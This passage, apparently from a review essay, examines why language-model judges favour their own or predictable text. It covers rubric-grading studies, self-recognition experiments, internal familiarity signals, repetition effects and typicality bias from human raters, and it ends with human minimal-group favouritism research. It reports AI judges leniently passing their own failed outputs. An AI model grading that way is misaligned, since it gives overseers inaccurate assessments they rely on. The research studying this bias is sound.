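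*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides evidence against the fluency account. In rubric-based grading, a judge decides whether a text meets each criterion on a list, such as containing no commas. The researchers measured how often judges marked a criterion as met when it was not. They divided each judge's error rate on its own work by its error rate on work from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

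The researchers used three sets of tasks. LiveCodeBench tests computer programs, and IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions, so software can determine the correct verdicts for both. HealthBench tests medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. Many of these criteria call for opinion, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the standard.

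To test whether perplexity explained self-preference, the researchers divided the outputs each judge graded into four groups, from most to least predictable to that judge. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench. If judges favored their own work only because it was predictable, comparing it with equally predictable work by others should have brought both ratios down to about 1. They concluded that perplexity didn't explain much of the self-preference.

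That conclusion depends largely on LiveCodeBench, where the 95% interval was wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. The HealthBench ratio was barely above 1, and the IFEval ratio was 0.94, with an interval that included 1. The grouping was also coarse, so even within the most predictable group, a judge's own work may have been more predictable than the rest. A preference for predictable text could therefore have caused some of the remaining difference. In the other groups, judges had too little of their own work for reliable comparisons. The analysis covered only the nine open models, leaving out GPT-5, whose LiveCodeBench ratio of 20.15 was the highest.

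Perplexity also does not easily explain why judges favor some languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the models to ignore the language, but most still favored English answers, at least when the question was in English. Fluency is an obvious possible cause, since models usually learn from far more English than Yoruba.

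The judges tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, including the languages of the answers improved predictions of its preferences even after the researchers accounted for perplexity. The improvement was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

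These figures may understate the role of perplexity, because the researchers couldn't measure it cleanly. An answer can be hard to predict because its phrasing is unlike the judge's, even when the judge finds its content likely. To reduce this problem, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's style, but they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. Models often split words from less common languages into many tokens, and the later tokens of a word can be easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a text in an unfamiliar language can have a lower perplexity per token than its unfamiliarity would suggest.

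### Self-recognition as a rival explanation

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can distinguish its own text from text by others, and they don't claim that it has any concept of itself.

Researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human summaries. They then gave each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate queries which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, and the other two also did better than chance overall. All three were best at recognizing their own summaries, and preferred them most strongly, when the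 other summary was written by a person.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 additional training to change how well they recognized their own text. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. Models trained instead on an unrelated task, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, fit the same trend.

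The training taught the models to answer correctly, with "1" or "2", when asked which summary was theirs. It probably did little to change how predictable the summaries were to them, so perplexity alone can't easily explain the rise in self-preference. But there may be a simpler explanation than recognition, which is that a model trained to choose its own summary keeps choosing it when given a similar prompt about which summary is better. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence and say they can't fully establish that recognition causes self-preference.

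They also labeled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels on XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labeled as theirs. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for Llama 2 or on CNN/DailyMail.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges scored the same text differently when its authorship label changed. The text's predictability can't explain the change, since the text stayed the same. In another experiment, the researchers removed stylistic clues to authorship, so that judges differed only in what they selected. The judges showed no significant self-preference once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and how strict each judge was. The researchers took this as evidence against fluency, because a judge's own selections should still have been the most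 familiar to it. But removing differences in style may also have removed most of the differences in perplexity, so this result is weaker evidence than the label effect. The label effect shows only that attributed authorship can matter when someone supplies it, not what influences a judge that sees no label.

Pombal and colleagues showed each judge unlabeled outputs and asked whether it had written each one. They then calculated self-preference separately for the judge's own outputs that it recognized and those it didn't. The table shows these self-preference ratios next to their perplexity results, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

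| Task | Most predictable outputs | Own outputs the judge recognized | Own outputs the judge didn't recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

On LiveCodeBench, judges were too lenient with programs they recognized as their own. When they didn't recognize their own programs, they judged them more strictly than other models' programs. Recognition made much less difference on IFEval, and on HealthBench judges didn't favor even the outputs they recognized. With all 12 judges included, self-preference on LiveCodeBench was 5.32 for the longest quarter of each judge's outputs and 0.90 for the shortest. If judges recognize long programs more easily, length could account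 for some of the apparent effect of recognition.

Recognition and fluency could also be parts of the same process. Many programs that detect machine-written text rely on perplexity, and a judge might similarly treat unusually predictable text as its own. The two explanations have different implications for text that is predictable to a judge but comes from another model. If judges favor only what they recognize as their own, they shouldn't favor such text unless they mistake it for theirs. Yet Wataoka and colleagues found that several judges favored it about as much as their own equally predictable text. Self-recognition also can't easily explain why the other four judges in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment favored GPT-4's descriptions.

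### When predictable text is also better text

A judge might favor predictable text because it is often better. A clear sentence is often easier to predict than a muddled one. A relevant answer is usually more predictable from the question than an irrelevant one, and a model that can answer the question correctly will give the correct answer a high probability. A judge that chose only on quality would therefore often choose the text with lower perplexity. But worthless text can also have very low perplexity, for example if it repeats one phrase over and over.

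Researchers have tried several ways of separating predictability from quality. Wataoka and colleagues used human preferences as the standard, so they counted a judge's response to perplexity as bias only to the extent that it was stronger than people's. But people can miss errors that a model detects. If those errors also make a text less predictable, a judge that finds them better than people do will seem biased toward predictable text.

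Panickssery and colleagues argue indirectly that quality alone can't explain the models' preferences, since they didn't measure the quality of the summaries directly. For example, GPT-4 might give its own summaries a 70% preference over GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% preference over GPT-4's. If both models were measuring only the same quality, the two figures would add up to 100%. In the experiments, such pairs added up to more than 100%. This shows that each model favors its own summaries more than the other model does, but it doesn't identify the cause.

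Awuni and colleagues checked quality against human judgments for some of their data. Two people agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and including those verdicts in the analysis didn't reduce the family effect. Since the two people disagreed on about a third of the pairs, they could have missed smaller differences in quality. But quality that every judge would value equally can't explain the effect, because the analysis compares different judges on the same answers.

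Perplexity could predict favoritism well without causing it, because judges may also differ in what they learned to value. Training can teach a model both to write in a certain way and to rate that kind of writing highly. The model would then find its own style predictable and also give it high marks. GPT-4's preference for its cautious list of blue items could have arisen this way.

On LiveCodeBench and IFEval, software checks whether the work meets the criteria, so a judge that passes failed work is wrong. But the mistake may not come from favoritism, because a strong model's failed programs may contain subtle errors that any judge would miss. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing programs that were about equally hard to grade, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the groups where it had made any such mistakes. For GPT-oss-120B, a smaller model from the same developer,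 the ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest of those groups, so difficulty may explain more of its result.

A judge can also misunderstand a problem that other judges understand. If a model misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the program. It would then pass its own mistake because it believes the program is right, even if it neither recognized the program nor preferred its style. Comparing work that judges in general find equally hard to grade doesn't rule this out. Such misunderstandings could therefore explain some of the self-preference on LiveCodeBench that perplexity didn't.

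*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tried to control for quality by using pairs of equally good answers. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other answer, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers. These results are a problem for a simple fluency account. If models generally find their own text more predictable, as Wataoka and colleagues' six open models did, and favor text because it is predictable, then most should favor their own answers when quality is equal. For the nine that favored the other answer, something else must outweigh any effect of predictability, unless the pairs weren't as evenly matched as they seemed. A simple recognition account has the same problem, since it also predicts that models will favor their own text.

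Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. An experimenter could have people write two versions of a product description that human readers rate equally, one worded to be more predictable to Llama and the other to Qwen. If each judge chose the version that was more predictable to it, a difference in quality that both judges valued couldn't explain the result. To rule out each model's learned preferences as the explanation, the versions would need to differ only in ways that training is unlikely to reward, such as a choice between equally plain synonyms. The experimenter could also ask each judge whether it had written either version. If judges still preferred the more predictable version after correctly answering no, that would be good evidence that predictability can influence them without self-recognition.

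## Whether models have anything like the human process

If a judge does choose the more predictable of two equally good descriptions, that would show that predictability affects its choice, but not how. The standard explanation for people is that they mistake a pleasant feeling of ease for a sign of quality or truth. A language model could have counterparts to some parts of this process but not others.

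### The same work for every word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does the same arithmetic on a token whether the model gave it a probability close to one or one in a million. People slow down at unexpected words, but a standard transformer uses as much computation on a predictable text as on an unpredictable one with the same number of tokens.

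Whether a transformer uses the same amount of computation on every token is a design choice. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes transformers that learn to use less on some tokens. The number of tokens that can take part in a layer's main computations is set in advance, and the network learns which ones to include. These models performed as well as ordinary ones trained with the same total computation, and each step of generating text could be at least 50% faster. Such a model could in principle use less computation on predictable words.

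Even in a standard transformer, the amount of computation varies somewhat. Later tokens take slightly more because the model relates each one to all the tokens before it. A rare word also takes more than a common one if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens, but the tokenizer follows a fixed scheme and runs before the network processes anything.

A model can spend the same amount of computation on two sentences and still process them differently. It might favor the right continuation of one sentence from its early layers, while in the other a wrong candidate leads until near the end. Lepori (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for this kind of competition in 20 open models. Measures of how the computation developed from layer to layer predicted human processing better than the final output alone did, though larger models weren't always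 more humanlike. How early a model settles on a prediction may therefore be a better counterpart to ease of processing in humans than the amount of computation is. However, Lepori didn't test whether models favor texts on which they settle early.

### Longer written reasoning

Reasoning models are a more serious exception. Developers train them to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the models write more for some questions than others. Every extra token requires another pass through the network, so these models use more computation on some questions.

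Models' effort sometimes tracks human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used on each item with the time people took to answer it. People took longer over longer items, but even after the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to write more about the items that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar correspondence for content moderation dilemmas. It also describes earlier research in which models wrote more about information that went against common associations, roughly as people respond more slowly to such information in tests of implicit bias. Reasoning length also seems to reflect what is hard for models. In *Think Fast* (2026), o3-mini used more reasoning tokens where accuracy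 without written reasoning was lower, with a rank correlation of about −0.7.

The correspondence between reasoning length and human effort is less reliable for the kind of material fluency researchers often use. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave models 50 items built around invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote more about the items that took people longer, but the results didn't support a general link. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their effort matched people's. It also calls token counts a coarse measure and suggests that depth of processing per token may be a better one.

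Written reasoning can't explain the original evidence for content favoritism, because none of the five judges in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues was a reasoning model. It could matter for newer judges, but the studies of written reasoning compare a model's effort with human response times or difficulty, and none tests whether a judge prefers the option it has to write less about. Even a correlation wouldn't show that writing less causes the preference. A judge might write little because it already strongly favors one text for some other reason.

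### Internal signals of familiarity

Even if a model doesn't save effort on familiar material, it might still register that the material is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals of familiarity in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate signals. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

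Some signals responded almost only to known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only to unknown ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The best of them worked for all four kinds of name. The signals for unknown names also responded more often to titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether these signals affected behavior, the researchers strengthened them artificially. With a stronger "unknown" signal, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made refusals slightly less common, and in one example led the model to make up an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

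The researchers found the signals in the base version of Gemma, but the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, which developers had trained to refuse when it lacked information. That later training seems to have given existing signals a new use. People can likewise learn how to interpret ease, as in the experiments that taught them to associate it with falsehood.

These signals are perhaps the closest known counterpart to a feeling of familiarity, since they reflect what information the model has and influence its output. They don't show whether a model can feel anything. The fluency analogy doesn't depend on the answer, because psychologists haven't established that fluency requires a feeling even in people.

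A larger problem is that Ferrando and colleagues studied refusals and invented facts, not judgments of quality. The signals they found also respond to names. Two advertisements for the same kettle contain the same brand name, so recognizing it wouldn't favor either one. A similar mechanism could explain content favoritism only if a model had a signal for familiar phrasing and that signal affected its recommendations.

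### Familiarity and stable beliefs

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined judgments of truth more directly in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They asked 21 open models whether statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

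The researchers counted the true statements that a model accepted at first but later stopped calling true. For city locations, the median model dropped slightly more than half of them after reading invented statements, compared with 27% after reading fictional ones. For word meanings, it dropped 49% or 67%, depending on how the researchers constructed the invented words, compared with 34% for fiction. The difference was less clear for medical treatments.

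These results show that unfamiliar context can make a model's answers less stable, but not that a model treats a statement as true because it is familiar, since the researchers varied the familiarity of the added material and not of the statements being judged. The effect also might not come from ease of processing, because a prompt full of places that don't exist might lead a model to treat the next place as nonexistent too and answer "neither".

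An exploratory analysis offers more direct support. In 15 of the 21 models, the statements that no longer counted as true included ones about rare or obscure things, such as ptomaine and nard. What a model treats as true may therefore be less stable when it has rarely encountered the subject. But the model probably also has less information about these subjects, so less certainty would be reasonable.

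Dies and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. When they retrained the classifiers with fictional or invented statements labeled as true, the classifiers dropped fewer than 8% of the statements they had previously accepted as true, and invented statements didn't always cause more drops than fictional ones. The test changed only the labels, not the models' internal activity, so it provides little evidence about how familiarity affects a model while it reads a prompt.

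### Repetition in the prompt

An experimenter can control familiarity more directly by repeating a statement. Repetition might make a model rate the statement as truer, or it might raise any rating the model gives, whatever the question. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, distinguished these possibilities with four scales:

- truth, from definitely false to definitely true
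- importance, from very unimportant to very important
- interest, from very uninteresting to very interesting
- sentiment, from very sad to very cheerful

If repetition raises only truth ratings, the effect resembles illusory truth. If it raises all four ratings about equally, the cause is probably something more general, such as a tendency to give higher numbers to familiar items.

The researchers wrote 100 new statements, including "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature." They recruited 1,000 people and simulated 1,000 participants with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. Each participant rated 32 statements on assigned scales, then rated 32 more, half of which they had already seen. The researchers described the change in a statement's average rating with the formula

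new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5),

where the old rating comes from participants who hadn't seen the statement before. Because 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale, the offset is the change for a statement with a neutral rating.

When the first rating used a different scale, the offset for truth was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in the model. Ratings on the other three scales did not rise significantly in either group. The tilt for truth was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in the model, so statements that already seemed true gained less. At an old rating of 5.5, the formula predicts almost no gain in people and a gain of 0.18 points in the model. The effect disappeared in both groups when participants rated truth both times, which fits other evidence that checking a statement early protects people from illusory truth.

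The model's pattern matches the human one remarkably closely, but its exposure to the statements was different. Since text-davinci-003 had no memory between queries, the second prompt had to list its earlier ratings, stating, for example, that it had rated how interesting a certain statement was. People received no such list. The model also rated some statements very differently from people, giving "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible score for truth. Its training text presumably contained many examples of people repeating and defending earlier claims, so it could have reproduced the human pattern without anything like ease of processing.

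In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer but small models on the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model could comment on, share or ignore each post. Then, within the same prompt, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on one of the four scales, this time from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the surrounding posts and collected 336,000 ratings.

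The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones, according to the researchers' main statistical model.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

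Bouleimen and colleagues classify Gemma's result as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose the most. But its other ratings rose too, and in the team's simpler analysis importance rose about as much as truth. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, most of all for importance, a pattern the team considers closer to mere exposure. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable change in truth or importance and rated repeated statements as less interesting, which might reflect mild skepticism or something like boredom. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on the other scales fell.

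The label "mere exposure" doesn't fit perfectly even for Qwen, because that effect concerns liking and none of the scales measures whether the model likes the statement. People can consider a statement cheerful or important without liking it.

A simple fluency account does not easily explain these results. A sentence is usually much more predictable to a model once it has appeared in the same prompt, so repetition probably reduced surprisal in all four models. Yet truth ratings rose by about a point in two of them and barely or not at all in the other two. If predictability makes a model more inclined to believe a statement, something else must determine whether that inclination affects its answers. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible.

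Repetition in a feed also carries information, since a claim that keeps appearing might be popular or spam. A model might also rate a statement as true to stay consistent with having shared or supported it in an earlier feed. An experimenter could reduce this last problem by having the model do an unrelated task with each statement, such as counting its words.

Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for 24%. Repetition, the choice of scale and the choice of model together accounted for 6.4%. The average effects are precise because there are so many ratings, but they don't reliably predict how a model will rate a particular statement in a particular feed. Larger models might also behave differently.

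### A taste that may come from human raters

Fluency could also influence models indirectly, through the human judgments used to train them. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people favor text that is easy to process, the language model could acquire that preference too.

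Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They were trying to explain why models give such uniform answers after this training. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, for instance, it told the same joke every time. They describe the reward for an answer as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability) + noise,

where the base probability is how likely a model was to write the answer before training on preferences. If α is greater than zero, people prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers. Typical answers in this sense have low surprisal for the base model.

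To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log probability per token under a large base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

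Training can then amplify the bias. If β is how strongly the training method keeps a model close to its base version, the ideal result of training is

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true usefulness/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If the base model gives two equally useful jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the trained model tells the first joke 69% of the time when γ is 2 and 92% of the time when γ is 6. A modest human preference can therefore become a strong one in the model. However, the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go directly into this formula, because they come from averages per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

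The evidence that typicality itself attracts people is weaker. HelpSteer's correctness ratings don't control for clarity or relevance, which can also make text more predictable. Zhang and colleagues also tested four other collections of preferences with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test didn't control for quality. In one of the collections, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

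Larger base models generally showed the pattern more strongly, possibly because they are better at predicting what a good answer looks like. This result would seem odd if raters were mainly choosing what was easy to read, because large models with a lot of training tend to match human reading times less well. Processing ease and quality may both contribute.

The uniformity of trained models' answers doesn't settle the matter either, since it could have another cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related loss of variety to training for following instructions. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that training on example answers can reduce variety before any training on human preferences. They got more varied writing by asking a model for several answers and their probabilities, but that method could work whatever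 the cause of the uniformity.

If models inherit content favoritism from people, those trained on similar human judgments should acquire similar tastes, which would help explain why all five of Laurito and colleagues' judges favored GPT-4's product descriptions. Inheritance might also explain why Wataoka and colleagues found that several judges responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But people preferred the human-written product descriptions, and exaggerating a human preference can't reverse it. The inherited preference would have to come from a different setting. For example, raters may like typical prose when a chatbot answers a question, and a model may then apply that preference to advertisements, where shoppers don't share it. Zhang and colleagues studied what models write, so they didn't test whether such a preference carries over to judging.

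### From familiarity to favor

Models therefore have only a partial counterpart to the human chain. The first link holds in a limited sense, because familiar names produce distinct internal signals and repeated text becomes more predictable. The saved-effort link fails for standard transformers that answer without written reasoning. Repetition increases belief in some models but not in others. No one appears to have tested whether familiarity itself makes a model rate a text more highly, which is the link that matters most for content favoritism.

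Ferrando and colleagues' method could help test whether models have anything like the human process. Researchers could look for a signal inside a model that responds to familiar phrasing, then strengthen it while the model reads one of two equally good product descriptions. If the model then preferred that description, and strengthening random signals had no such effect, that would be evidence of something like misattribution, because the added familiarity would have nothing to do with the product. If strengthening the signal changed the model's estimate of how common the phrasing was but not its recommendation, the model would register familiarity without treating it as a sign of quality.

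## Why people favor groups formed on arbitrary grounds

Fluency can lead people to prefer a text even if they don't know or care who wrote it. The minimal-group effect depends instead on whether a person belongs to the same group as the one deciding (the in-group) or to another (the out-group).

In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's studies at a holiday camp, groups of boys became hostile to each other when they competed in contests that only one side could win. To test whether such conflict is necessary for people to take sides, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to remove every ordinary reason for doing so, such as a shared history or a common interest.

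### Dots, paintings and chance

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, reported two series of experiments with schoolboys aged 14 and 15. In the first, 64 boys estimated how many dots they had seen on a screen. The experimenters told each boy privately whether he belonged to a group that guessed too high or one that guessed too low, but they had assigned the groups at random. The boys went to the same school and already knew each other to some extent (Age of the Sage, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*), but nobody knew which group anyone else was in.

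Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys still favored their own group, whether they were giving out rewards or penalties.

In *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, Neeson describes the second series of experiments, in which 48 boys looked at slides of paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters told the boys that their preferences would determine their groups, but again assigned them at random. This time the experimenters wanted to know what the boys were trying to achieve, so they offered choices in which several goals conflicted.

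Boys who believed they liked the same painter might have favored each other because they felt they had something in common. Billig and Tajfel (1973) ruled this out in *Social categorization and similarity in intergroup behaviour* by telling boys that chance had decided their groups. The boys still favored their own groups, and did so considerably more than other boys favored people with similar tastes when nobody had mentioned groups. So similarity wasn't necessary for favoritism, and the idea of a group had a stronger effect than similarity.

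### What one choice can reveal

The boys made their choices from matrices, which were tables with two rows of numbers. Each column offered one way of paying the two recipients, and the boy had to pick a column. In one matrix with 13 columns, the payment to the in-group member rises from 7 points to 19 in steps of one, while the payment to the out-group member rises from 1 to 25 in steps of two. These are four of the columns:

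| In-group member gets | Out-group member gets | In-group lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Someone who wants equality should choose 13 points for each member. Someone who wants the in-group member to get as much as possible should choose 19 for that person, even though the out-group member then gets 25. Choosing 7 for the in-group member and 1 for the out-group member gives the in-group member the largest lead, but 12 fewer points than the 19 they could have received.

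A choice of 19 points for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member is ambiguous, because it's best both for the in-group member and for the two recipients combined. Other matrices separate those goals. To measure the desire for the in-group member to get more than the out-group member, experimenters can swap the rows of the same matrix. The last column then gives 25 to the in-group member and 19 to the out-group member, which is best for the in-group member, for the total and for the in-group member's lead. A person who cares only about the in-group's points or the total will choose the last column in both versions, and a person who cares only about equality will choose the middle column in both. If someone chooses the last column in the swapped version and the sixth column (12 and 11) in the original, the shift of seven columns, out of a possible 12, measures how much they wanted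 the lead.

Tajfel and colleagues found that the total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. The in-group's profit did affect their choices, but the clearest effect came from their attempt to give the in-group a lead, even when that meant less money for the in-group. Fairness also influenced the boys, so a typical choice was a compromise rather than 7 and 1.

The boys couldn't pay themselves, but self-interest could still have mattered, because each boy would receive whatever the others gave him and might have expected his own group to treat him well if he treated it well. Suppose every boy receives one payment from a member of his own group and one from a member of the other, both from the matrix above. If everyone chooses 19 and 25, each boy gets 44 points. If everyone chooses 13 and 13, each gets 26, and if everyone chooses 7 and 1, each gets only 8. An exchange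 of favors within the group could explain generosity toward the in-group, but it doesn't easily explain why the boys would give up points to put their own group ahead.

### Four explanations

Tajfel and colleagues at first suggested that the boys were following a "generic" norm, a general rule in some societies about how to behave toward out-groups. The boys may also have been trying to do what they thought the experimenter expected. If an adult tells a boy which group he's in and then asks him to divide money between the groups, he might conclude that the groups ought to matter. If either explanation is right, people should favor their group more when the situation suggests that favoritism is expected, and less when it emphasizes fairness. But most people also know a norm of fairness, so unless the norm explanation specifies which norm people will follow, it can fit almost any result.

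Tajfel and Turner (1979) developed a different explanation, social identity theory. It holds that people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Members of a minimal group can compare only points, which would explain why they want their group to have more than the other. The theory also suggests that favoring their group should make people feel better about themselves. In support of this, Lemyre reported that discriminating in favor of the in-group restored people's self-esteem.

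Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed that people expect members of a group to help one another. A person who helps one member can expect help later, perhaps from a different member, while a person who refuses may lose a good reputation or even a place in the group. Psychologists call this theory bounded generalized reciprocity. It treats favoritism as a habit that usually benefits the person who has it, and implies that people will favor their group mainly when other members could know about it.

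Cadinu and Rothbart (1996) based their explanation on people's views of themselves. When someone joins an unfamiliar group, the only member they know well is themselves. Most people think fairly highly of themselves, so if they assume that the other members are like them, they will think highly of the group too. This self-projection explains good opinions of an in-group better than it explains unequal payments, unless people also think that better groups deserve more.

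Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish between caring more about in-group members and expecting them to behave better. Social identity theory is mostly about the preference and reciprocity mostly about the expectation. The explanations also make different predictions about the matrix and about a recipient who doesn't know which group the decider belongs to:

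| Explanation | What should attract people in the matrix | If the recipient doesn't know the decider's group |
|---|---|---|
| Social identity | A lead for the in-group | Favoritism continues |
| Expected reciprocity | More points for the in-group | Favoritism disappears or weakens |
| Self-projection | More for the in-group, by an unspecified amount | Favoritism continues |
| Norm or experimenter's expectations | Whatever the norm or experimenter seems to call for | Favoritism continues if people think the rule applies in private |

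### When nobody knows the decider's group

Researchers can test reciprocity by changing what people expect in return. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes an experiment in which Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn told people how others had supposedly treated them in earlier rounds. Participants who heard that the out-group had favored them, and that their own group hadn't, stopped favoring their own group. When participants believed that their own group had favored them, their favoritism could become stronger.

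This result is hard to explain by self-projection, because learning who gave them points shouldn't change how people see themselves. It fits reciprocity well. A norm could also explain it, but the norm would have to be to return favors, not simply to support the in-group.

A stricter test is to hide the decider's group from the recipient. In an experiment by Jin and Yamagishi (1997), people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain more by refusing to. Players always knew when their partner belonged to their own group, but the partner knew the same about them only in some games. They cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members when both players knew, but about equally with each when the partner didn't know. Social identity theory would have predicted at least some favoritism even then, since the partner still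 belonged to the in-group.

Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022) got a different result from a similar test. They divided students at Kyoto University into Klee and Kandinsky groups, then asked them to imagine having 300 yen and to decide how much to give a partner. The experimenters would double whatever a player gave. If both players gave everything, each would end up with 600 yen, but a player who kept everything while the partner gave everything would end up with 900.

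The 176 students in the analysis gave more to the in-group than to the out-group. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations when the partner knew the student's group and 0.41 when the partner didn't, so hiding the student's group reduced favoritism by about 40%.

Students who worried more about what others thought of them showed somewhat more favoritism when their group was known, with a correlation of 0.17. When it was hidden, the correlation was 0.14, which wasn't statistically significant. But the two correlations didn't differ significantly, and the researchers estimated they would have needed about 350 people to detect the kind of difference they were looking for. So this is weak evidence that concern for reputation explains the larger effect.

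The study's design may also explain some of the remaining favoritism. Each student played with both in-group and out-group partners, which made the comparison obvious. The students also received the same payment whatever they chose, so they could give the answer they thought the researchers wanted without losing money.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), covers experiments on both arbitrary groups and natural ones, such as nationalities. On average, people cooperated more with in-group members than with others, by 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve in both cases, a random decision about an in-group member would be more generous than a random decision about someone else about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if group membership made no difference.

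The effect depended on whether the players could affect each other:

| Situation | In-group advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.32 |
| One person's decision can't affect what the other does in return, as in a dictator game | 0.19 |
| Each person's outcome depends on the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.42 |

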